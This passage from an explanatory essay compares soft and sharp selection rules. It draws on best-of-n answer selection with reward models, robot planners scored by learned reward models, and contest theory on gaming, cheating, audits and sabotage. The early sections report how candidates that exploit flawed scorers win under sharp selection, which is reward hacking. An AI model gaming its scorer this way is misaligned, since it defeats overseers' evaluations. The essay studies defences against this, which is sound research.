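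Sharper weighting often did serious damage. With a reward model trained on crowd workers' labels, it cut a simulated running robot's true return from 480 to 262, whereas with a perfect scorer it raised the return from 884 to 980. In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the reward model was trained on 300 comparisons by one of the researchers. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest weighting, but never at λ = 10 or above. The labels were good, since 97.6% of the researcher's decided comparisons agreed with the true ranking. But the reward model needs to correctly rank the behaviour the planner favours, and accuracy on ordinary clips does not measure that.

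Sharper weighting did some of the damage even with a perfect scorer. It lowered a hopping robot's return from 575 to 396 because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and did not account for the robot falling later.

Bakshi and Bose also tried drawing a single plan at random, using the weights as probabilities. This did worse than averaging on the running robot and the drawer, so the benefit in these tests came from giving less weight to the highest scores rather than from randomness. A selector usually can't average written answers, so it has to pick one.

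### Correcting the scores

A selector can also improve the scores before choosing the top-scoring answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) compared this method with a random draw. One language model wrote up to 200 answers to each grade-school maths problem, and four language models, including the one that wrote the answers, scored every answer by the probability they assigned to it. The researchers fitted a weight for each scorer using 200 problems with known solutions, then tested the weights on 1,119 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

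| Model writing the answers | Single answer | Strongest best-of-n baseline | Fitted scores, random draw | Fitted scores, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

With the same fitted scores, the top-score rule beat the random draw for all four models, though the gap was small for the strongest. This is because randomness mostly adds mistakes once the scores are reliable. For example, if the scores give the right answer a 70% chance and a wrong one 30%, the top-score rule always returns the right answer, while a random draw returns it 70% of the time.

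Reweighting was less successful for the robot arm. Khattar and colleagues used the same method to fit new weights for safety and progress. With the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion of the hardest tasks involving people rose from 68% under soft selection with the old weights to 86% with the new ones. Over all the tasks not used for fitting, it rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the arm that responded too weakly, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. The new weights also made selection softer, because for both arm faults a given difference in safety or progress counted about a quarter to a half as much as before. These results therefore mix the effects of better weights and softer selection.

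Another approach lowers the scores of unusual candidates, because a reward model is more likely to misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its errors are larger on unusual answers, so the researchers subtract the error from each answer's score as a penalty. They then pick the answer with the highest remaining score, with no randomness. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

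| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, choosing a smaller n would have recovered almost 8 points, and the penalty added about 3 more. A smaller n or a softer rule limits the effect of the scorer's errors, while the penalty corrects some of them. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best.

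The penalty offers no protection against an exploit that looks ordinary. Part of its success may also come from catching formatting errors. In one case that Yu and colleagues examined, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also broke the required format, which makes it easier to recognise as unusual.

Ichihara and colleagues tested two simpler corrections, again always taking the top score. One penalises responses that differ in meaning from the other candidates. With the scorer that had a correlation of only 0.09 with the judge, it beat best-of-128 in 62.2% of comparisons, but with most other scorers the two performed about equally. The other penalises short responses and won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons. A randomised version of the first penalty won only 51.2% of comparisons with the 0.09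 scorer, where the original had helped most.

The straight-line rule of Huang and colleagues is also pessimistic but does draw at random. In their tests on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their method kept its gains. In several cases, it also beat best-of-n when the researchers had not tuned the number of candidates. Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Huang and colleagues' paper, consider the method too conservative, noting that it struggled to beat a well-tuned best-of-n for most combinations of language model and reward model.

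### Finding the right sharpness

No single value of λ was best in all of these tests. In the robot-arm study, the best value ranged from 2 to 16 depending on how the scorer was flawed, even though the researchers had put the scores on a common scale.

Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images with an artificial scorer that was wrong at a chosen rate. They used 200 questions to fit λ, the weight on the scorer's scores. When they allowed only positive weights and kept the model's own probabilities unchanged, the best λ fell to 0 once the scorer was right 40% of the time or less, about the level of random guessing. When they allowed negative weights, the best λ became negative, because a scorer that does worse than chance can help identify answers to avoid.

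The best rule may also differ from one prompt to the next. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the rule to each prompt's score distribution. If high scores are rare, they use exponential weights, which strongly favour the top candidates. If many candidates score near the maximum, they move towards weights that rise linearly with the score, since choosing sharply among those candidates gains little and may favour errors. They report better results than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. The adjustment needs only the scores, not the true rewards, so it cannot show whether a particular high score is deserved.

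Bakshi and Bose set the sharpness by estimating the scorer's error on the planner's own proposals. They ranked 100 pairs of proposed plans by true return, compared these rankings with the scorer's, and used straight-line weights that became gentler as the estimated error grew. This was the safest remedy they tried. On the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, it kept 86% to 94% of the return that the trained policy achieved without search, so turning search off would have been better for those two tasks. Where search did help, the rule limited its influence. Labelling the planner's own attempts and adding them to the scorer's training data helped most.

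Any such calibration depends on the quality of the judgements behind it. A robot in use would need a person to rank the pairs of plans, and the calibration will not detect a bias that this person shares with the scorer. Wahi also warns that a tuned λ carries information from one selection to the next. A developer who keeps retuning it against the same flawed judge can end up fitting the whole system to that judge's errors, even if the generator never changes.

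## How does sharpness change what a competitor gains by inflating its score?

The tests so far used the same candidates under every rule. But contestants and applicants who know the rule can change what they submit, and how much they change it depends on what a higher score is worth to them.

### What one more point is worth

Under soft selection, raising a score by a small amount ε multiplies the candidate's weight, exp(λ × score), by about 1 + λε. If the candidate's chance of selection is p, this adds λεp to the chance, but the total of all the weights also grows, which takes away λεp². Per point of score, the chance therefore rises by

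λ × p × (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is one half, and shrinks towards zero when selection is nearly certain or very unlikely. A larger λ multiplies the whole expression, but when the scores differ it also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks p(1 − p). When two rivals are tied, p stays at one half, so only the multiplication matters.

| Gain in the chance of selection, two rivals | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
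|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per point, when tied | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Per point, when one point behind | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| From a half-point exploit, when one point behind | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| From a two-point exploit, when one point behind | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 | nearly 1 |

The first two rows are rates for very small increases, which is why they can exceed 1.

Under a sharp rule (λ = 8), a rival who is clearly behind gains almost nothing by inflating its score by half a point, but a two-point exploit that puts it in the lead wins nearly the whole prize. Softening the rule to λ = 1 halves the value of the two-point exploit but makes half a point of inflation about 70 times as rewarding. Softening therefore helps if the scorer has one large flaw that proposers can find, but it can backfire if they can find many small ones.

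A competitor one point behind gains the most per point of inflation when λ is about 1.5. In general, the gain per point peaks when λ is about 1.5 divided by the gap in scores, so for a competitor three points behind it peaks near λ = 0.5. When there are only two competitors, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the leader gains as much from a small inflation as the one who trails.

When more candidates compete, inflating a score by a small amount raises the chance of selection by less. If n candidates tie, each has a chance of 1/n and gains λ(n − 1)/n² per point, which is 0.25λ for two candidates and 0.09λ for ten. A larger field weakens large exploits less. With ten tied candidates at λ = 4, a two-point exploit still raises a candidate's chance from 0.10 to 0.997.

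### Choosing between quality and gaming

A competitor gains the same amount from a higher score whether the increase comes from honest improvement or a trick, so a rule that makes gaming less rewarding also makes quality less rewarding. A small model illustrates this.

Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 4. Each chooses an amount of honest effort, q, and an amount of gaming, g. (Here q no longer stands for the top fraction of candidates.) Each rival's score is q + g, but only honest effort raises true quality. Honest effort costs q²/2 and gaming costs g², so each further unit of either costs more than the last.

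Without gaming, the selection is a standard contest. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (Goel and Goyal, 2023) studies two rivals whose chances of winning depend only on the gap between their efforts, where an effort of x costs x²/2. When the rivals are equal, each one's effort equals the prize multiplied by the rate at which its chance of winning rises with its lead, measured at a tie. Under soft selection that rate is λ/4, so a prize of 4 produces an effort of λ.

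Gaming adds one more condition. At a tie, another point of score is worth 4 × λ/4 = λ. Another unit of honest effort costs q and another unit of gaming costs 2g. Each rival keeps adding to both until the cost of one more unit equals its value, which gives

q = λ and g = λ/2.

Halving the sharpness λ from 1 to 0.5 halves each rival's honest effort, from 1 to 0.5, and its gaming, from 0.5 to 0.25. Gaming makes up one third of the score in both cases.

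Since the two rivals game equally, each still wins half the time, and the selector gets a candidate of quality λ whoever wins. If only one of them knows how to game, that rival wins 62% of the time at λ = 1, although the two have the same true quality. At λ = 0.5 it wins 53% of the time.

The formulas fail when λ is high. Up to a λ of about 1.3, a rival's payoff has a single peak, and no change of plan can improve on the formulas. Just below λ = 1.6, making almost no effort becomes the better choice, so the formulas stop describing an equilibrium. At λ = 2, for example, they have each rival put 2 into honest effort and 1 into gaming for an even chance of a prize worth 4. The prize is worth 2 on average and the effort totals 3, so each rival would rather do nothing. But if one gives up, the other can win with very little effort, which gives the first a reason to compete again. No pair of fixed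 choices is stable, and the rivals have to vary their efforts unpredictably.

Under the top-score rule, honest effort in this equilibrium ranges from 0 to 2.31 and averages 1.54, while gaming averages 0.77. The share of gaming is still one third, because a competitor reaches any given score most easily by combining two parts of quality with one part of gaming. Just before the formulas fail, at λ = 1.58, honest effort is 1.58 and gaming is 0.79. Moving from the top-score rule to λ = 1.58 therefore leaves average gaming almost unchanged, and a selector who wants less gaming needs a much softer rule than that.

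A selector that cares only about the true quality of the candidate it picks may still prefer the top-score rule, despite the gaming. Under that rule, the rival who happened to try harder wins, so the winner's true quality averages 1.85. The average is 1 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5, and the top-score rule does better here than any setting of λ up to 1.58.

### Adding a penalty

A softer selection rule can deter gaming entirely when gaming carries a fixed risk. Suppose audits impose an expected penalty of 0.1 on anyone who games, whatever the amount. If both rivals start out honest, with q = λ and g = 0, each point of score is worth about λ to a rival considering gaming. Gaming of λ/2 therefore brings in about λ²/2 and costs λ²/4, a net gain of about λ²/4 before the penalty. Once that rival also readjusts its honest effort, the exact gain is 0.06 at λ = 0.5, which is less than the penalty,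 and 0.24 at λ = 1, which is more.

At λ = 1, the gain from gaming exceeds the penalty. Halving λ to 0.5 cuts that gain to about a quarter, which is less than the unchanged penalty, so both rivals stay honest. They switch from gaming to honesty when λ falls below about 0.64.

A softer rule also lowers quality, because honest effort at λ = 0.5 is half of what it is at λ = 1. A selector who could raise the expected penalty to 0.25 would deter gaming at λ = 1 without losing any honest effort. A softer rule is more useful to a selector who cannot audit more often or punish more heavily.

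### The mix depends on the costs

The constant share of one third comes from the assumption that both costs are quadratic. If the cost of honest effort stays at q²/2 but the cost of gaming changes, the results differ.

| Cost of gaming | Gaming's share of the score, λ = 0.5 | Gaming's share of the score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| g² | 33% | 33% |
| g², plus a fixed penalty of 0.1 | 0% | 33% |
| g² + 0.6g | 0% | 17% |
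| g³ | 45% | 37% |

In the third row, competitors lose 0.6 per unit on even the first bit of gaming, perhaps because it takes some skill or troubles the conscience. Nobody games unless a point of score is worth more than that, so a soft rule removes gaming altogether.

In the last row, a little gaming takes almost no effort, but each further point quickly becomes harder to gain. Adding fashionable keywords to a grant application might work this way, since the first few take a minute but a page full of them looks absurd. Softening the rule then reduces real work more than it reduces gaming, so gaming makes up a larger share of a smaller total. If both activities took constant effort per point, competitors would use only the easier one, and softening the rule would change only how much of it they did.

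The score may also miss some of a competitor's true quality. Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, recall an argument by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that firms may avoid tying pay closely to measured performance, because employees paid that way would neglect the parts of the job that nobody measures. A softer rule would leave more effort for those parts. The two-rival model omits this effect, so it understates the case for a softer rule wherever the score misses much of what matters.

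### Tullock contests

In a Tullock contest, a competitor who produces output x wins with probability proportional to x^r. The exponent r, called the decisiveness, has the same role as λ. At r = 0 every competitor has an equal chance of winning, and as r grows without limit the contest approaches the top-score rule.

Suppose n equal competitors want a prize worth V and each unit of output costs 1. Raising x slightly increases the chance of winning by r × p × (1 − p)/x per unit. In a tie p is 1/n, so an extra unit of output is worth r(n − 1)V/(n²x). Setting this equal to the cost of 1 gives

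x = r(n − 1)V/n².

For two competitors and a prize of 4, this comes to x = r. As in soft selection, effort rises in proportion to sharpness.

Increasing the sharpness r raises each competitor's spending only while competing is worth the cost. With n competitors and a prize worth V, each expects to win V/n and spends r(n − 1)V/n². This formula holds up to r = n/(n − 1), where spending equals expected winnings. The limit is 2 for two competitors, who each spend half the prize for half a chance of winning it, and 1.11 for ten.

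Past the limit, competitors randomise, as in the two-rival model. Morgan and colleagues show that, if the marginal cost of effort is constant, average total effort in the symmetric equilibrium then stays at V. Two equal rivals therefore exert the same average effort at r = 2 as at r = 10 or under the top-score rule. A selector who softens the contest from r = 10 to r = 3 does not reduce effort of any kind, including gaming.

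If each extra unit of output costs more than the last, total output peaks when the sharpness r reaches the limit and falls beyond it. For n competitors with costs proportional to x^c, the limit is c × n/(n − 1), so two rivals with quadratic costs reach it at r = 4. From there on, competitors gain nothing on balance, so their total spending equals the prize. Because costs rise with each unit, a given total spending produces the most output when everyone contributes equally. Beyond the limit, competitors randomise, which makes their contributions unequal and lowers output.

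Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, study contest organisers who compete for entrants. They find that when organisers want to maximise total effort and can adjust only r, any r of 2 or more is an equilibrium choice, even though a softer contest could attract more entrants by leaving them more of the prize. Since the limit n/(n − 1) never exceeds 2, each of these settings extracts the full value of the prize. The result counts all effort alike, but an organiser who suspects that much of it is gaming has less reason to maximise the total.

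A Tullock contest is equivalent to soft selection on the logarithms of the scores, with λ = r, because x^r equals exp(r × log x). The odds therefore depend on the ratio between two scores rather than the difference, which changes which exploits are most effective. With r = 1 and two tied rivals, adding ten points to one score raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.67 if both started at 10, but to barely more than 0.5 if both started at 1,000. To reach a chance of 0.95 from a tie, a competitor must multiply its score by 19, whereas under soft selection on raw scores with λ = 1 it need only add about 3 points. A logarithmic scale is therefore a simple defence for selectors whose scores have no upper limit, as long as proposers cannot inflate their scores by multiplying them.

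### Effort comes from near ties

The same incentives appear when the selector always takes the top score but luck disturbs the scores. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed two workers competing for a promotion. Each worker's output is a chosen level of skill, μ, plus random luck. The one with the higher output earns W₁ and the other earns W₂. In equilibrium,

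marginal cost of μ = (W₁ − W₂) × f(0),

where f(0) is the probability density of a zero difference between the two workers' luck. A slightly higher μ changes the result only if the workers would otherwise have almost tied, and f(0) measures how common such near ties are. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, f(0) is 0.28/σ, so twice as much luck halves the incentive.

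Soft selection is a special case of adding random noise to each score and taking the top total. The chances are exactly those of soft selection when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.28/λ and comes from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random values. The density of near ties is then λ/4, the same as the slope in the two-rival model. A λ of 1 therefore corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 points, and a λ of 4 to 0.32 points. Morgan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Tullock contests, where the noise applies to the logarithm of output. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020), a study of promotion contests with sabotage, explains that luck multiplies effort in the Tullock form and adds to it in the exponential form.

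Lazear and Rosen noted that their equilibrium exists only if luck matters enough. When luck matters too little, the equilibrium fails in the same way as it does at high λ. They also showed that an employer can respond to more luck by widening the gap between the two wages until workers invest as much as before.

A selector could restore the effort lost under a softer rule by offering a bigger prize, but that would also bring back the gaming. In the two-rival model, a prize of 8 at λ = 0.5 produces the same honest effort and the same gaming as a prize of 4 at λ = 1. Large exploits are more attractive with the bigger prize and softer rule. When the rivals are tied, inflating a score by two points is worth 1.85, compared with 1.52 with the smaller prize and sharper rule.

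More randomness can leave the incentive unchanged or even strengthen it. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compare two kinds of luck that both range from −1 to 1. Values near zero are the most common in the first kind, while the second has mostly values near the two ends and so has three times the variance. Both produce the same effort with two or three competitors, but the higher-variance kind produces more with four or more. A change in noise lowers effort in every contest if it moves each pair of percentiles further apart, because near ties then become rarer throughout the distribution.

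Adding chance in a crude way can leave most of the incentive to inflate a score intact. Suppose a selector takes the top score nine times out of ten and draws lots the rest of the time. With two candidates, narrowly overtaking the leader still raises a candidate's chance of selection from 0.05 to 0.95, which is 90% of the gain under the top-score rule. To weaken the incentive, the odds of selection have to change gradually with the score.

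A uniform draw from the top half also has a sharp cutoff, but at the median rather than at the top score. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the candidate scoring 2 can raise its chance of selection from zero to one half by inflating its score just past 3.

### Unequal rivals

The results change if one rival in the two-rival model has a head start in true quality and both know about it. A further point is still worth 4 × λ × p × (1 − p) to each rival, so both put in the same amount of effort. The table shows each rival's honest effort, and the effort each puts into gaming is half that amount.

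| Head start | Honest effort, λ = 0.5 | Honest effort, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 3 points | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 points | 0.14 | 0.03 |

When one rival has a three-point head start, softening the rule from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 increases both honest effort and gaming by about 65%. Under the sharper rule, the leader is so likely to win that neither rival gains much from raising its score, so both try less. Economists call this response in the weaker rival the discouragement effect. The softer rule makes the outcome less certain, which gives both rivals more reason to raise their scores, through honest effort and gaming alike.

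The selector still gets a better candidate from the sharper rule in this case. The sharper rule picks the stronger rival 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the softer rule, and that outweighs the loss of effort. Measured from the weaker rival's starting point, the chosen candidate's average true quality is 3.04 under the sharper rule (λ = 1) and 2.75 under the softer one (λ = 0.5).

One competitor's gaming can also discourage another's honest work. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call a contest suppressive if extra effort by the leader makes the other competitor's effort less productive, and they show that every Tullock contest is suppressive. Soft selection is too. For example, two tied rivals at λ = 1 each gain 0.25 per point. If one inflates its score by 3, the other's gain drops to 0.05 per point, which may be too little to justify honest work.

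Morgan and colleagues find that in large contests with many levels of ability, more accurate ranking spurs on competitors near the winning threshold but discourages the weak and lets the strong relax. Total output rises only if the first effect outweighs the other two. A perfectly accurate ranking can produce the most output only when differences in ability are moderate, because it makes too many people give up when abilities are nearly equal and lets the strongest coast when abilities differ greatly. Drugov and Ryvkin cite a similar result by Wang (2010) for two rivals in a Tullock contest, where the best value of the sharpness parameter r falls as the rivals become more unequal.

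Morgan and colleagues use the Dutch weighted lottery for university places as an example. They suggest it may have made pupils study harder, because weak pupils kept some hope of a place and strong ones could not be sure of one. This is a prediction from their model, and they offer no data on studying. It also fits the medical school version imperfectly, because pupils safely above the cutoff at 8 had nothing further to gain.

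In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (2020), Drugov and Ryvkin examine the common models of one-off contests and find no robust theoretical basis for the discouragement effect, the idea that differences between competitors lower total effort. Depending on the model, these differences can raise total effort or lower it. A selector therefore cannot assume that a softer rule will increase effort when competitors are unevenly matched.

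Goel and Goyal show another way to increase effort in an uneven contest, besides softening the selection rule: when the contest can end in a tie, breaking ties in favour of the weaker rival makes both rivals try harder. But the selector must know who is weaker, and a known advantage for the weak gives rivals a reason to look weak, as when basketball teams lose on purpose.

### When fiercer competition lowers effort

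Fiercer competition can reduce effort even among equals. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) study equal contestants for whom each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. They prove that making prizes more unequal, adding contestants or merging small contests into a larger one always discourages effort. They suggest that softer grading curves and promotion contests within divisions, instead of across a whole firm, could raise output. *Choosing your own luck*, which builds on their work, specifies that the result applies when the highest effort wins the highest prize with no luck involved, and that more unequal prizes raise effort if each extra unit is easier than the last.

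The theorem is about multiple prizes, but it also applies to a lottery for the selector's single prize if the odds depend only on rank, as in a draw from the top fraction. This is because contestants who care only about their average winnings value a one-in-three chance of the prize the same as a third of the prize. The theorem does not directly cover soft selection, where the odds depend on the scores themselves.

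In a contest among four equal contestants, with a prize worth 1 and a cost of x² for an effort of x, each contestant's effort averages 0.40 under the top-score rule. If the selector rejects only the lowest score and draws one of the other three at random, average effort rises to 0.49. Under the top-score rule, contestants often make only a token effort because they are unlikely to win, and sometimes make a very large one. Under the draw, a moderate effort is usually enough to avoid last place, so efforts are more even. Because cost rises faster than effort, more even efforts give a higher average for the same total cost. If each unit of effort had the same cost, the average would be 0.25 under both rules.

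If the contestants can also game, and the cost of gaming is quadratic too, average gaming rises by a fifth, as honest effort does. The softer rule also gives the selector a worse candidate, because the draw often passes over the best of the four. The winner's effort averages 0.73 under the top-score rule and 0.53 under the draw. Morgan and colleagues similarly conclude from their own model that an organiser who wants the most output from everyone should leave some noise in the ranking when costs are rising, whereas one who benefits only from the winners' output should make the ranking as accurate as possible. The first case may fit an employer awarding a promotion, and the second fits a program that returns one answer out of ten.

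Between these extremes, the best rule depends on what the selector can change and what it knows. *Optimal contest design* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2023) lets the organiser choose both the prizes and how observed effort translates into chances of winning. The best contests in this model keep the prizes as equal as possible and the winning rule moderately sharp. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2025) considers an organiser who does not know how luck affects the results and wants to guarantee as much effort as possible in the worst case. A winner-takes-all prize is risky for this organiser because it puts all the incentive at a single cutoff, where near ties may be rare. With quadratic costs, the worst-case loss of effort compared with the best scheme could reach 35.5% for four contestants and 98.9% for ten.

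Their best scheme gives a prize to every rank except the last. In a very large contest, the prize at percentile z is proportional to −log(1 − z). If these prizes are treated as chances of selection in a lottery by rank, a candidate at the median has 0.7 times the average chance, one at the 90th percentile has 2.3 times and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6 times. Such a lottery protects the organiser against unknown luck but not against gaming, because the effort it guarantees is whatever raises the score, which can include gaming.

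## Do people cheat less when a contest is noisier?

Some gaming is all-or-nothing, such as taking a banned drug or inventing a reference. In most models of such contests, noise makes cheating less valuable, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. The laboratory evidence is less direct because most experimenters varied the prizes rather than the noise.

### What a cheat gains

Suppose two rivals put equal effort into a Tullock contest, and cheating multiplies a competitor's output by 1.2. If only one cheats, the cheater wins with probability 1.2^r/(1.2^r + 1), which is 0.545 at a decisiveness r of 1, 0.59 at r = 2 and 0.86 at r = 10. Under the top-score rule, the cheater always wins. If both cheat, the advantages cancel and each wins half the time.

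With a prize worth 4, cheating therefore raises a rival's expected winnings by 0.18 at r = 1, 0.36 at r = 2, 1.44 at r = 10 and 2 under the top-score rule. If both rivals put in equal effort, this gain is the same whether or not the other one cheats. When the expected penalty is smaller than the gain, both will cheat, and neither will have a better chance of winning than if both had been honest.

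Deterring a larger cheat takes a much softer selection rule. If cheating doubles output, a lone cheater wins with probability 0.67 at r = 1, 0.97 at r = 5 and 0.999 at r = 10, so lowering r from 10 to 5 barely reduces the temptation to cheat.

### When rivals adjust their effort

Competitors who know that a rival is cheating may also change how hard they work. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) models this with the decisiveness fixed at 1. Two teams divide a prize in proportion to their output. Each team has a contestant, who does the work, and a manager, who does none but takes part of the winnings. Both members say whether they want the team to cheat, and a random draw decides whose wish counts. The contestants then learn which teams cheated and choose their effort. An audit catches each cheating team with a fixed probability, and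 caught teams pay a fine.

If cheating multiplies output by δ and the contestant keeps a part W of the full prize, each contestant's equilibrium effort is

W × δ/(1 + δ)² if one team cheats, and W/4 if both or neither do.

In their experiment, W was 60 and cheating doubled output. Each contestant's optimal effort was 15 in an even contest and 13.3 when only one team cheated, because a lone cheat makes the outcome more lopsided. If the second team also cheats, the contest is even again and optimal effort returns to 15.

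After subtracting the cost of effort, a contestant earns 15 if both or neither cheat, 26.7 if only they cheat and 6.7 if only their rival does. Before any fine, cheating therefore gains a contestant 11.7 against an honest rival and 8.3 against a cheating one. Lowering the decisiveness to 0.5 makes the contest noisier and reduces these gains to 5.4 and 4.9. An expected fine of 6 would then deter cheating in the noisier contest but not in the original one. The noisier contest would also halve honest effort, from 15 to 7.5.

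### How people behaved

Wu and Bayer tested whether cheating falls when managers must pay part of the fine. They assigned 248 people to fixed teams for 20 rounds, with a 25% chance that an audit would catch a cheating team. The contestant paid either the whole fine or two thirds of it. The table shows how often participants wanted their team to cheat.

| Who paid the fine | Fine | Predicted | Observed | Contestants | Managers |
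|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant only | 55 | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| Contestant only | 65 | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| Both | 55 | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Both | 65 | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |

Sharing the higher fine reduced cheating by about 11 percentage points in the last ten rounds, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.073). Sharing the lower fine should have increased cheating, because it would tempt contestants without deterring managers, but it made no difference. In a further test with a fine of 40, sharing should have raised the cheating rate from 50% to 100%, but the observed rates were 58% and 63%.

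In the main test, cheating gained a manager 5 units on average, very close to the manager's share of the expected fine, which was 4.6 at the lower level and 5.4 at the higher one. Managers responded much more to whether they had to pay than to how much.

Cheating was unprofitable on average for contestants who bore the whole fine, since the expected fine was at least 13.8 and the gain at most 11.7. They still chose to cheat more than 40% of the time. A softer rule may therefore leave a good deal of cheating in place even if it makes cheating unprofitable.

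### Audits and sharpness

In *Cheating in contests*, Gilpatric (2011) modelled two rivals who choose how hard to work and how much to cheat. According to Wu and Bayer's summary of the paper, auditing both rivals or neither deters cheating better than auditing each independently.

A simple version of the 1.2 example shows how audits interact with sharpness. Suppose that a cheat who is caught cannot win the prize but pays no fine, and that everyone puts in the same effort. If everyone else is honest, a competitor has no reason to cheat once the chance of an audit reaches the level in the table.

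| Decisiveness r | Audit chance needed, two competitors | Audit chance needed, ten competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% |
| 10 | 42% | 75% |
| Top-score rule | 50% | 90% |

Larger contests need more audits because an honest competitor among ten has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, and so has little to lose. Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016) report in *Don't hate the player, hate the game* that models by Gilpatric and by Dmitry Ryvkin also imply more cheating as the number of contestants grows. Wu and Bayer note that fines are crucial in large contests in Ryvkin's model.

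The same example shows why joint audits, which check both rivals or neither, can work better than independent ones. With two rivals, r = 2 and a 10% chance of an audit, if both cheat and the audits are independent, each gets the prize with probability 0.495, partly because a cheat who escapes wins whenever the other is caught. Staying honest against a cheat gives only 0.469, so both cheat. Under joint audits, a cheat can't escape while the other is caught, and each rival's chance of the prize when both cheat falls to 0.45. Honesty is then the better reply to a cheat, although cheating is still better against an honest rival. At r = 1, independent audits at the same 10% rate are enough to keep both honest.

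The selector can also choose whom to audit. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* shows that the leader has more reason to cheat than the trailing player when audits are rare, but less when they are common. Basing audits on contestants' starting positions or final ranks can deter all cheating more efficiently than monitoring everyone equally. For example, auditing the losers has no effect when the only punishment is forfeiting the prize.

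Stricter enforcement does not always reduce cheating, however. *Cheating in contests* (2016), a model of doping that shares its title with Gilpatric's paper, finds that when drugs can replace legal effort, closer monitoring or a smaller prize may increase doping. A softer selection rule might also increase cheating because, like a smaller prize, it reduces the incentive to pull ahead of a tied rival. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* shows that an organiser who tolerates some misconduct may end up with less of it than one who forbids it all.

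### Sabotage

Competitors can also improve their chances by lowering a rival's score. In *Nice guys don't always finish last*, each unit of sabotage cancels one unit of a rival's output. Honest effort costs 1 per unit, while each further unit of sabotage costs more than the last. Contestants increase their honest effort until one more unit is worth 1. Cancelling a unit of a rival's output is then also worth 1, so they add sabotage until its marginal cost reaches 1.

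The equilibrium amount of sabotage therefore does not depend on the prize or, by the same reasoning, on sharpness. In an example with a prize of 80 and r = 1, two willing saboteurs each put in 22 units of honest effort and 2 of sabotage. At r = 0.5, honest effort would fall to 12 and sabotage would stay at 2.

The result changes if honest effort also gets harder with each unit. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, gave effort and sabotage quadratic costs and added luck to each worker's output, drawn uniformly from a fixed range. As in Lazear and Rosen's model, more luck weakens the incentive as a smaller wage gap does. Doubling the width of the range or halving the wage gap would halve both effort and sabotage.

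The experiment varied the wage gap, the total wages, the wording of the instructions and whether participants could send messages or commit sabotage, but luck always ranged from −60 to +60. In each group, one participant acted as the employer and chose the wages, and three others chose effort from 0 to 100 and sabotage from 0 to 50. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and 336 students took part across all versions.

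Effort and sabotage both rose with the wage gap, but less than predicted. Each extra unit of gap added 0.110 to effort, against a prediction of 0.292, and 0.041 to sabotage, against a prediction of 0.083. Compared with equal wages, the smallest gap (48) added 7.1 units of effort and 4.4 units of sabotage, while the largest (192) added 20.9 units of effort and 8.2 units of sabotage. Reducing the gap from 192 to 48 thus removed two thirds of the extra effort but about half of the extra sabotage.

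Workers in the basic version chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage even when wages were equal and it could not earn them more money. A plain lottery would remove the financial reason for sabotage but might not stop it. Describing a workplace in the instructions and calling the destructive option "sabotage" reduced its level by 2.6 units, about as much as narrowing the wage gap by 65.

The employers chose the gaps themselves, so groups with large gaps may have differed in other ways. But comparisons within the same groups also showed more sabotage under unequal wages than under equal ones. A study of professional football, cited by Harbring and Irlenbusch, provides some support from outside the laboratory. In it, Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that a larger reward for winning went with more attacking play, but also with more yellow cards and more defenders, and they used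 these last two as signs of sabotage.

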